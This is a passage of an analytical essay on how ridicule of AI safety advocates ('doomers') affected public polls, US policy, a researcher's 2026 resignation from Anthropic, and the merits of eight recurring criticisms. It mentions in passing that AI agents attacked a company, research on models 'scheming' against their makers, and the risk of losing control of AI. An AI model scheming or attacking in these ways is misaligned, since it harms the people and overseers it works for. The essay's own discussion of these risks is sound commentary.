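*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried. Ridicule could produce this pattern, because people who think a subject is a joke are less likely to read about it. But people who are already worried also read more, so the pattern could appear without any ridicule.

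### The public

Most Americans now tell pollsters that AI is dangerous. In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 adults, 53% said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) adds that 63% thought AI would probably become too advanced for people to control. In a poll for the Associated Press a year later, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. According to the headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a September 2026 CBS News poll found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

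These figures are easy to overinterpret. Hardly anyone will tell a pollster that human control of AI is unimportant, and people who say that AI will probably destroy humanity don't behave as if they expect it to. In the YouGov survey, 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. In the five-country survey cited against ControlAI's approach, concern about losing control of AI fell sharply. The polls asked different questions in different countries, so they can't be used to tell whether the public is becoming more afraid. They do show that many people accept an idea that experts tried to discredit with comparisons to Mars and lightning strikes.

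The polls also measure only belief in the danger, not trust in the people who warn about it. In Egelhofer's experiment, insults lowered trust in scientists but not belief in a claim one of them made. AI safety advocates could therefore have lost credibility even as the public came to share their worry.

Nobody seems to have published an experiment testing whether the word "doomer" makes people take a warning or its author less seriously. One would be easy to run. Researchers could show the same warning to several groups, describe its author as a scientist to one group and as a doomer to another, and then ask everyone about both the author and the danger. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* comes closest, with a survey of people before and after a serious event at Harvard. But the audience was already worried before the event, putting the chance of extinction or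 something similar at 50.5% on average, and people who would have laughed at the subject probably didn't attend.

### Governments

"Doomer" became a political word in 2023. In late October President Biden signed an executive order that put some limits on AI development, and several well-known researchers and investors, including Garry Tan of Y Combinator, attacked the people they thought had inspired it. Tan told TheWrap for its article *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* that doomers might be "unintentionally aiding big tech firms", because only the biggest companies could afford to follow strict rules. Ng went further and accused large companies of spreading fear of extinction to avoid competing with free, openly published AI. Critics call this regulatory capture, meaning an industry gains control of the rules that are supposed to restrain it.

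David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became President Trump's chief adviser on AI in 2025. That August he wrote on X that the "Doomer narratives were wrong", and in October he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, denied that the company wanted to harm start-ups, and pointed out that a California safety law it had supported exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

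Sacks told CBS News in September 2026 that talk of AI harming people was "becoming a panic" and that AI companies were responsible for safety (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). By then, several of those companies were asking the government to help slow the whole industry down. Sacks replied that they could slow down on their own, and that the law should make them pay for any harm their products caused rather than require approval in advance. Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*, was delighted with the reply.

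The challenge is reasonable, since a company that thinks its product might kill everyone doesn't need permission to stop. Employees of the leading AI companies had already answered it in July, when 1,171 of them wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. A company that stops loses its customers, and the danger hardly falls if its rivals continue. The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing everyone at once. Sacks's alternative, liability, should deter ordinary accidents by making companies pay afterwards, but a company has no reason to fear lawsuits over a disaster that leaves nobody alive to sue. The European Union will soon test liability on ordinary accidents, as its strict product liability rules take effect on 9 December (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former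 AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

People who wanted more regulation also worried about regulatory capture. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, called Trump a fool for saying no regulation was needed, but warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Sacks treated the companies' self-interest as a reason to avoid new rules, but Noah thought it meant the government should write them without the companies' help.

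The Trump administration's main objection to slowing down was that China would keep going, not that the fear was silly. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying the United States couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Someone can believe this and also believe that AI might escape human control. In the same article, Dean Ball, who helped write the administration's AI plan before joining OpenAI, warned that a "genuine loss of control event" was possible.

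Members of Congress have meanwhile proposed going beyond the annual safety reports in California's SB 1047. The news site Transformer described three of their proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in what they would add to that:

- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, would not add binding federal safety standards for companies to meet.
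- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow the government to require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow.

None of the three had become law by early December, and Sacks's party controlled the White House. But the "doomer" label had clearly not stopped members of Congress from raising such ideas. It hadn't won the administration much public support either. In the Associated Press poll, 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, though few thought either party had an advantage on the issue.

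### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent about three years, mostly at OpenAI, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI really believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives and senior researchers toned this down in the press "to sound sensible". Leahy and Alfour had made much the same accusation three years earlier, but Coxon was describing colleagues he had just left. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Coxon left two months before he would have received his Anthropic shares.

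Coxon's colleagues gave him unusual support. Evan Hubinger began his reply to Coxon by saying that Coxon was right. The same reply contained his remark that AI could kill everyone, which Wennerberg found too calm. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote, speaking for himself, that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Fortune, 2026). Paul Christiano, whom Leahy and Alfour had accused of the "loudest silence" in 2023, now said that he saw a "meaningful risk" of permanently losing control of AI "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, cautioned that Hubinger's figure of more than 10% was a personal estimate and that many researchers put the risk far lower.

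Bode (2026) quickly mocked Coxon's warning in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, stressing Coxon's age and his four months at Anthropic. He described the worried researchers as "overpaid young gentlemen from IT" who had been "spooked by their own card tricks". He also said Coxon believed software would soon gain "full human-level awareness". This made the warning easier to laugh at. Coxon had written about machines that improve themselves, and a system could be dangerous without being aware of anything. Bode took some risks seriously, including automated cyberattacks and criminals using AI to make biological weapons. He was angry that reporters covered the apocalypse and neglected corruption and the collapse of ordinary regulation.

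Others personally attacked Coxon. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) wrote that people "apparently on the right" were trying to destroy Coxon's reputation. They had spread false claims about how long he had worked at Anthropic, and one thread had portrayed him, without real evidence, as a Democratic operative. Someone had called him an entry-level employee, although he had spent more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI. Marcus rejected these attacks and thought Coxon had done a service by revealing what people inside the companies believed.

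Marcus then used mockery himself, calling Coxon a "card-carrying member" of the doomer party and dismissing "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies". He also argued that even if a superintelligent machine wanted to take over, someone would still have to explain how it could kill every last human, and said he had never seen anyone do this well.

Other critics criticized the company or questioned whether the warning was useful. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport was more shocked by Hubinger's agreement than by Coxon's resignation. Forlini (2026) began her article with "Another day, another doomsday AI post" and complained that Coxon hadn't told people what to do.

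Despite this, Coxon drew wide attention. His post had more than 115 million views after a day and more than 150 million after two. Anderson Cooper interviewed him on television, and Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reported that the story dominated headlines and cable news. Within a week, Sam Altman and Elon Musk were calling for slower development. On 29 September, technology executives met Trump, who said that the United States must not lose its lead over China. That evening, in PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026), Marcus, who had been ridiculing doomers less than three weeks earlier, agreed with them that the companies needed outside control.

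Coxon wasn't solely responsible for these demands. Employees of AI companies had published their request in July, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face before he resigned. The attacks on him may also have done harm that view counts don't measure, because researchers who are thinking of speaking out now know that strangers may make up a political career for them.

### Why concern spread while the ridicule grew

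The simplest explanation for why ridicule and influence rose together is that influence attracts mockery. According to TheWrap, fear of extinction went mainstream in 2023 through open letters and television interviews, Barack Obama voiced worries about AI, and Biden signed his executive order on AI. Only then did several prominent researchers start "pushing back hard". Few people mocked the Singularity Institute in 2005, when it had little influence. The increase in ridicule therefore doesn't show that ridicule was helping the field, or that it was failing.

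Mockery may have had little effect on the field's credibility. The median AI researcher put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from advanced AI at 5% in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, despite Ng's jokes before the first and LeCun's before the third. This fits the experiments in which ridicule barely changed anyone's beliefs, and the American polls in which a majority was worried after a decade of Terminator jokes. But Janes and Olson found that watching someone else be ridiculed made people conform, even though it gave them no new reasons to agree. If mockery affected scientists the same way, it would have changed what they said in public but not their anonymous survey answers.

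There is some evidence that mockery cost the field credibility. In May 2023 hundreds of AI scientists and other public figures signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which ControlAI later showed to parliamentarians. The organisers wrote in their introduction that it can be "difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks, and that the short statement was meant to overcome this. Researchers had first told Grace anonymously seven years earlier that they saw a 5% chance of disaster. If ridicule kept them quiet, it might have delayed acceptance by up to seven years.

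The real delay was probably much shorter, because researchers also had less reason to speak up in 2016. Many thought machines able to outperform people at everything were still decades away. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys alone, researchers' combined forecast for when such machines would have a 50% chance of existing moved from 2060 to 2047. A researcher could therefore have come to see the risk as urgent without changing her estimate of how large it was.

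The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and the famous converts who followed explain the timing better. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on neural networks, left Google to warn about AI. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the award with him, also began to campaign that year. LeCun, the third winner, disagreed with them, so scientific prestige alone didn't settle the matter.

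Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 with an even grimmer forecast than Coxon's, and risked about $2 million in shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asked why Coxon's warning had spread when so many earlier ones had not. Critics were at least as scornful in 2026 as in 2024, so a decline in ridicule can't explain the difference. The obvious differences are that AI agents had recently attacked a real company and that senior people still working at Anthropic agreed with Coxon in public.

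Converts such as Hinton may have mattered partly because ridicule had kept other worried experts quiet. Hinton announced his departure at the start of May 2023, and the extinction statement appeared before the end of the month. He could hardly have changed so many experts' minds in four weeks, and the survey that October found the same median as the year before. More likely, many of the signatories were already worried, and signing became much less embarrassing once Hinton's name was at the top of the list.

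## Which of the mockers' charges were right?

People can come to believe something for bad reasons, so the spread of concern about AI doesn't prove the mockers wrong. Eight complaints about AI safety have recurred since 2010, and critics have made most of them both politely and as jokes. The complaints are easier to check now because the dates in some forecasts have passed, researchers have run experiments, and one of the field's most careful early critics has explained why he changed his mind.

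### A polite critic and a funny one

Karnofsky took AI seriously before he criticised the Singularity Institute. In a 2010 post for GiveWell, he called it "a shame that many laugh off" discussion of AI's risks, though he didn't think the institute was a strong choice for donors. In 2012 he gave his reasons at length on LessWrong, where the institute's supporters would read them.

Karnofsky's main worry was that the institute wanted to build an all-powerful machine and trust a theory to keep it friendly. Even if 100 highly qualified people had checked the theory, he thought there was a greater than 90% chance that switching the machine on would end in disaster, because complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them first. He also thought the institute had overlooked a safer design, which he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, finds the best route and lets the user decide whether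 to take it, whereas an agent would find the route and drive it. Karnofsky argued that an advanced AI could remain a tool, with no goals of its own and so no reason to deceive anyone. He also doubted that AI would leap straight from ordinary software to superintelligence. He thought it more likely that specialised programs would change the world so much along the way that the institute's theory would no longer apply.

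The institute also looked badly run. In 2009 it lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of its $541,080 budget, and Karnofsky could find no satisfactory public explanation. He told readers what would change his mind and showed a draft to the institute's new director, Luke Muehlhauser, who generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or ones the institute had never clearly answered.

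Muehlhauser went further in the comments under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He said he had solved almost every management problem by reading what experts advised, asking people who had solved it before, and doing what they said. When he phoned the institute's advisers, most told him that the institute had never asked for their advice. This made him want to say that it had "tested every method except the method of trying". Yudkowsky wrote that he had known he lacked the ability to run the organisation. Karnofsky can't take all the credit for the reforms, which had begun before his post, but he later wrote that the institute had fixed some of the faults he named.

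Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016) is the text of a talk Cegłowski gave in Zagreb. He begins by setting out Bostrom's case in six premises, fairly enough that a believer could accept the summary. Then he imagines a robot that writes jokes and improves itself over a weekend until everyone who hears it dies laughing. He tells the audience he wants to "vaccinate" them against the scenario, not convince them of it. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) still recommended the talk.

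Some of his arguments have held up. He pointed out that AI was succeeding because engineers trained fairly simple neural networks on huge amounts of data, which is also how they later built GPT-3. He joked that people who can't make a secure webcam won't write a flawless moral code for a superintelligence at the first attempt. Karnofsky had already made the same point. But it is a reason to fear superintelligence, and it counts only against the people who hoped to build a safe one.

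Other arguments have held up poorly. Cegłowski thought an AI might need decades of childhood before it could threaten anyone. He also suggested that it might be as lazy as his brilliant former roommate, who lay around playing *World of Warcraft*, but the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were not lazy. He compared AI risk to string theory because nobody could study it by experiment "given our current technology". That was fair in 2016, but investigators can now read agents' messages to find out why they misbehaved.

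Cegłowski's opening example also works against his conclusion. Before the first atomic test, physicists at Los Alamos calculated whether the explosion could set the atmosphere on fire. They could trust the answer because they understood nuclear reactions well. Later in the talk, Cegłowski compares the modern understanding of minds to alchemy. If he is right, nobody can yet do the equivalent calculation for AI, and his audience had less reason to relax than the physicists did.

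### "It's a cult built on one man's authority"

Cegłowski asks his listeners to imagine strangers in robes who come to the door with an irrefutable argument that a UFO is on its way. He says a sensible person ignores the argument because everything else about the visitors suggests a cult. He finds the same signs in AI safety: an all-powerful being, an urgent mission and a need for money.

Some of Karnofsky's criticisms would fit a cult, though he didn't use the word. He thought the institute's supporters tended to explain disagreement by assuming that other people were less rational, and mostly listened to people who already shared their assumptions. He had read most of Yudkowsky's Sequences and enjoyed them, but he said they didn't prove that Yudkowsky was rational, just as good essays on basketball wouldn't prove that their writer could play.

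Yudkowsky did have unusual power over LessWrong in its early years, and he used it to ban discussion of Roko's basilisk. In other ways the institute behaved very unlike a cult. It handed its management to Muehlhauser, whom one commenter described as an untrained intern with no outside status, and its staff discussed their own failures in public. The most popular post in LessWrong's history was an attack on the institute.

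The field has since grown far beyond Yudkowsky's control. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe four ways its ideas spread: online communities that offer forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and competitions with prizes. Many ordinary academic fields recruit in similar ways. A notice for a talk by Ahmed on the Princeton CITP website makes the more interesting criticism that the field's culture "fuses their moral convictions and knowledge claims". Someone who has chosen her job, friends and donations because she expects a catastrophe would find it painful to learn she was wrong.

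Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* shows how easily this could happen. Many researchers in the San Francisco area work, live and socialise together, and a small circle of donors linked to effective altruism pays for much of the work. The largest, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has given more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI since January 2024. It is also Transformer's main funder, which gives Transformer some reason to go easy on it and makes the criticism more credible. The article also notes that academics often marry each other and that most expert communities are tribal. AI safety's insularity is a real fault, but it is common among professions and does not make the field a cult.

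### "It ignores academic standards"

RationalWiki's editors mocked LessWrong for passing off old ideas as new ones. Karnofsky made a similar but more useful complaint that the institute published little for its size and had passed up chances to test itself against outsiders, for example by inventing something other people would find valuable.

AI safety researchers still often skip the usual checks. Many post their findings on LessWrong first, and computational linguists told Transformer that newcomers from AI safety "reinvent" existing methods. In 2023 Krueger reported that researchers outside universities gave him three reasons for not publishing in academic venues: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write academic papers, and they were too busy. He warned that some senior academics put LessWrong's users at the peak of "mount stupid", where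 people know very little but feel very sure.

Weak checking can affect the results. One group of critics compared research on AI "scheming", in which a model secretly works against its makers, to 1970s experiments that tried to teach apes language. The ape researchers badly wanted to find language and read too much into the animals' behaviour. The critics pointed out that most papers on scheming come from a small, close-knit group of people who already expect dangerous AI to arrive soon. They wanted stronger evidence of the risk, and weren't suggesting that anyone ignore it.

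The field's defence is that peer review is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research group Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is "like three years in the rest of the world". Peer review in computer science also works badly, because overworked reviewers increasingly get ChatGPT to do it. Researchers across machine learning now post papers online before review. These are good reasons to publish quickly, but they don't explain why someone would fail to look up earlier work.

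The field has become more conventional since Karnofsky wrote. Russell opened a research centre at Berkeley in 2016, and university students now compete for places in AI safety. But the complaint was right about the Singularity Institute, and it is still right about much of the work published on forums.

### "They speak outside their expertise"

In 2012 Karnofsky asked why so few people with relevant expertise endorsed the institute. He suspected that AI researchers had a strong argument against it that they hadn't bothered to write down. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he recalls that many people he spoke to found the institute's ideas "wacky" and "silly". At the time, he also took this as a sign that a good counterargument existed.

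Karnofsky went looking for it in 2013, when he moved to San Francisco and began meeting people who worked on AI. He got the impression that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the subject, or avoided it "for fear of appearing unserious", and that many had no concrete reason for dismissing it. When Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, Karnofsky expected AI researchers to ignore it or criticize it harshly. Instead, Russell agreed that there was a real problem, and none of the critics Karnofsky read convinced him. He also saw no AI researcher make the argument he had made about tools. Meanwhile, researchers were getting excited about reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding actions that work, and which might make agents easier to build than tools.

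By early 2015 Karnofsky had concluded that no established field had the expertise he had been looking for. In 2016 he announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that Open Philanthropy would make AI risk a major priority. That September he summarized his change of mind in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*.

Karnofsky was careful, but he clearly fell into Price's reputation trap. He assumed that people laughed because somebody had checked the idea and found it wrong, but as far as he could tell, nobody had. His account isn't impartial. By 2016 he had made friends in the field and thought much better of effective altruism, and he admits that this affected his judgement. But he had also wrongly predicted how experts would react to Bostrom's book, and that is better evidence than a change of feeling.

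The mockers were still right that the early field was overconfident. Karnofsky remembers that the institute's staff seriously thought they might build a human-level AI themselves, well ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky's talk of diamond bacteria a decade later was also overconfident.

But expertise in building AI has been a poor guide to where AI is going. In December 2024, more than a thousand researchers who had published at leading AI conferences predicted when AI would solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054, but AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026.

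### "It rests on tiny probabilities of huge losses"

Cegłowski sees "enormous numbers multiplied by tiny probabilities" as the mark of AI alarmism. He quotes Bostrom's suggestion that if the happiness of each future life were a single teardrop of joy, the tears could fill the oceans every second for an unimaginably long time. He calls this a heavy burden for a twenty-year-old programmer, and says communist governments used the same sort of promise to excuse the misery around them.

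Many of the institute's supporters had told Karnofsky that even if the institute was weak and its reasoning poor, its goal mattered so much that a tiny chance of success made it a good investment. He called this argument a form of Pascal's mugging.

When the case for a donation rests on a tiny chance of preventing human extinction, it depends entirely on a probability that the donor has made up. By one of Bostrom's estimates, extinction would prevent at least 10¹⁶ future lives. If a donation has one chance in a trillion (10⁻¹²) of preventing extinction, it saves 10,000 lives on average, which no malaria charity could match. But nobody can tell a chance of 10⁻¹² from one of 10⁻²⁰, and with the smaller number the same donation saves a ten-thousandth of a life.

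The institute's leaders rejected the argument too. Yudkowsky had invented the term "Pascal's mugging" in 2007, and he and his colleagues maintained that the chance of disaster was large. AI researchers' median estimate of 5% supports them. A 5% chance of eight billion deaths is 400 million expected deaths, so the case for concern doesn't depend on counting future people.

A narrower version of Karnofsky's objection is right, because a risk can be large even if a particular organisation can't reduce it. He advised donors who cared about extinction not to support the institute just because nobody else was working on the problem, and suggested they save the money until someone better came along. The charge was therefore right about many AI safety donors, although it is wrong about the main argument for AI safety.

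### "It cries wolf"

Some of the field's alarms have been false. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because people might misuse it. It released the model nine months later, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Alexander writes that Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, constantly insisted that its work was too dangerous to release. A precaution can be reasonable even if it proves unnecessary, but Critch and Krueger had good reason to worry that too many unnecessary precautions would teach people to stop listening.

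The warning about extinction is much harder to judge. How much a safe year counts against someone depends on what she predicted, though people often say that the doomers have been wrong every year so far. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance within ten years, spread evenly, gives it about a 1% chance each year. She expected the first five years to pass safely with 95% probability, so five safe years are hardly evidence against her. Someone who gave a 50% chance of disaster in a single year should lose a lot of credibility if that year passes safely.

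Most people in AI safety also expect the danger to come when AI is more capable than people, so years without a disaster before then are even weaker evidence of whether they are right. Criticizing them because no disaster has happened yet is therefore unfair, but it will also take a long time to tell the good forecasters from the bad ones. Their predictions about how fast AI would improve are easier to check.

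### "AI is overhyped"

People have accused AI researchers of hype for as long as the field has existed. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared their work to alchemy in 1965. This charge matters to AI safety because its early critics mostly argued that dangerous AI was too far off to think about, like overpopulation on Mars.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts from roughly the previous eighteen months, including his own, with what happened.

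| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long it takes a skilled person | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
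| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two test scores were higher than most people's but still far too low. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were the main group to be too optimistic, but Todd thinks anyone who read their "six months" as six to eighteen months would have done well. Even *AI 2027*, which critics had mocked for predicting such fast progress, was fairly close, since events have moved 70–90% as fast as in its story. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted in July 2025 that AI would soon make great advances in mathematics, Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

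Todd isn't a neutral judge, because he co-founded 80,000 Hours, which has long steered people towards AI safety, and he chose which forecasts to score. But he reports his failures in detail. He gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve a major open mathematics problem by the end of 2027, and he thinks his forecast of AI revenue may prove too high. The forecasters also had an excuse, because progress had sped up in 2024 and nobody knew whether it would stay fast.

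Critics of hype can still point to the economy. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. Anyone who said in early 2025 that AI would transform ordinary work within a year or so was exaggerating. But the critics who said the technology itself would soon stall were wrong.

Fast progress has removed the most popular reason for laughing at AI safety in 2015, which was that highly capable machines were a very long way off. It doesn't prove that AI will kill anyone, because a machine that is brilliant at mathematics might still be easy to control.

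### "Talk of extinction distracts from present harms"

Cegłowski ended his talk with an old saying that if everyone contemplates the infinite instead of fixing the drains, many people will die of cholera. He wanted programmers to think about surveillance and how people use AI to exploit each other. The 2023 *Nature* editorial that Price answered made the same complaint.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present problems. The researchers ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, all American except 1,500 Britons in the second. Some participants read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep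 the writing consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*. All participants then rated what AI might do.

If the distraction theory were right, people who read about extinction should have worried less about immediate harms than the control group did. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign of this:

| Effect of reading about existential risk | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
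|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI could cause existential harm (1–5 scale) | Up 0.28 | Up 0.25 |
| Belief that AI could cause immediate harm (1–5 scale) | Up 0.18 | Up 0.12, which could be chance |
| How serious immediate harms would be (1–10 scale) | Down 0.42, just short of significant | Up 0.11, which could be chance |
| How likely immediate harms are (1–10 scale) | Up 0.36, which could be chance | Up 0.07, which could be chance |

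The only result that fits the theory, the fall of 0.42, came from the second experiment and disappeared when the researchers repeated the question with 4,800 new people. In every group, participants also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. Hoes doesn't seem to have wanted to help the field. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post that welcomed the result, complains that she announced the result with a reference to "sci-fi doom".

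The experiments measured what people said straight after reading a few headlines, but critics such as *Nature*'s editors were at least as worried about governments and companies. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, accepts that the result counts against the simplest version of the theory but notes that it does not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulation. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make well-documented harms less visible.

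In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found this institutional version largely unsupported. They note that Governor Newsom vetoed California's bill on catastrophic risk but signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes, and that President Biden's executive order covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. But Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about extreme risks, and a few examples can't show what politicians would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. Swoboda and colleagues also concede that addressing present problems and preventing catastrophe sometimes compete. For instance, a rule that makes companies remove biased material from their training data might do nothing to prevent an AI takeover.

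The charge that AI safety is a distraction is strongest for careers and donations, because a year or a dollar spent on AI can't be spent on something else. Cegłowski complained that believers would rank AI above malaria, starving children and war, and some of them do. Effective altruists began with a strong interest in global health, and many later moved to AI. If AI safety has drawn resources away from anyone, it is probably people with malaria, who seldom come up in arguments about biased algorithms. Whether that was a mistake depends on how large the risk from AI is, which the two sides still dispute.

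### "The warnings are marketing"

By 2026, the most popular charge was probably that AI companies talk about extinction out of self-interest. Alexander describes three versions of it. The companies might want to make their products seem powerful enough to run an office, to draw press attention away from plagiarism and water use, or to bring about strict rules that only large companies can afford to follow.

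Alexander calls all three "clearly false", and his best evidence is historical. In October 2013 Amodei discussed the danger of superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others in a long meeting, when he had no AI company and no job in the technology industry. Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records the discussion. In it, Muehlhauser talks about organising workshops and trying to write grant applications, and Yudkowsky plans to describe some unsolved problems, "maybe on Facebook for the first draft". They could not have been protecting the share price of Amodei's company, because he helped to found it more than seven years later.

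In 2017, when Amodei was an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race between AI developers and hoped to get them to cooperate. He hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI companies that would work with an international body. Hedley told the *New Yorker* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the plan would help the company raise money. If Hedley remembers this correctly, at least one of OpenAI's leaders didn't see safety as a way to make money.

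Alexander also points out that many worried experts have nothing to sell. Most of the researchers in Grace's surveys were academics, Bengio wasn't affiliated with a major AI company, and people such as Kokotajlo and Coxon gave up or risked a fortune to speak. LeCun, the best-known scientist who isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Alexander overstates this a little by saying that Hinton wasn't affiliated with a major AI company either, since Hinton worked for Google until he resigned to speak out. Alexander also co-wrote *AI 2027* and is a longstanding member of the community he is defending.

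In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball makes a subtler case for the other side. He thinks the AI industry has taught the public to see its engineers as geniuses who make things nobody else can understand. Reporters then treat anything the engineers say about danger as expert testimony, and the engineers' claim to be dangerous seems to confirm their brilliance. He was dismayed that hardly any journalists asked why Coxon or Hubinger should know the chance of human extinction.

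Ball suspects that the engineers have come to believe their own myth, not that they are lying, so Alexander's proof that Amodei was sincere in 2013 doesn't refute him. His theory has more difficulty explaining the people who worried about AI before there was much of an industry. Yudkowsky and Bostrom spent years warning about superintelligence when companies had no such product to promote, and most of the AI profession ignored them. The industry inherited the story from its critics, so it can't have imposed it, though it may well have helped to spread it.

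A company can also benefit from a belief it sincerely holds. Transformer accuses AI companies of "safety-washing", in which leaders warn of catastrophe and then present themselves as the responsible people who must build the technology before someone worse does. But a former OpenAI researcher told the publication that the company set "a much, much lower bar" for publishing claims about AI's benefits than about its drawbacks. A company that saw fear as good advertising would be unlikely to make the drawbacks harder to publish.

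Nobody has shown that the warnings bring in money. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold, to $25.2 billion, in the year after ChatGPT appeared, and the fear that AI could cause human extinction became widely known in the same year. Swoboda and colleagues think that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the fear, and that frightening the public would be a risky way for a company to avoid regulation. A researcher could fairly easily test whether warnings raise what customers will pay, by showing business customers the same product with and without a warning from its maker and asking them to name a price.

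### The verdicts

It is often hard to say who made a charge first, because the same charges appeared in jokes, comment threads and polite essays at about the same time.

| Charge | Verdict | Who made it first, as far as is known |
|---|---|---|
| It is a cult built on one man's authority | Partly upheld for LessWrong around 2010, refuted for the field today | Mockers |
| It ignores academic standards | Upheld for the early institute, partly upheld now | Civil critics, including Karnofsky by 2011 |
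| It speaks outside its expertise | Partly upheld, though no other field had the expertise either | Unclear |
| It rests on tiny probabilities | Refuted for the main argument, upheld for some early supporters | Yudkowsky himself, in 2007 |
| It cries wolf | Partly upheld for warnings about particular models, untested for extinction | Unclear |
| AI is overhyped | Refuted for AI's abilities in 2025–26, partly upheld for its economic effects | Critics of AI in the 1960s |
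| It distracts from present harms | Refuted for readers' opinions, untested for funding and regulation | Both, by 2016 |
| The warnings are marketing | Refuted as an explanation of where the fear came from, untested as a sales method | Unclear |

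## Where has mockery hardened both sides?

Several of the mockers' charges were at least partly right, and people in AI safety ignored some of them for years. Critics, in turn, have dismissed evidence that AI systems can behave dangerously. Both are signs of entrenchment, in which people harden their position and give less weight to the other side's arguments and evidence. Experiments on correcting false beliefs suggest that contradiction alone rarely has this effect, but mockery could, by giving people a reason to stop listening to the people mocking them.

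### Explaining critics by their motives

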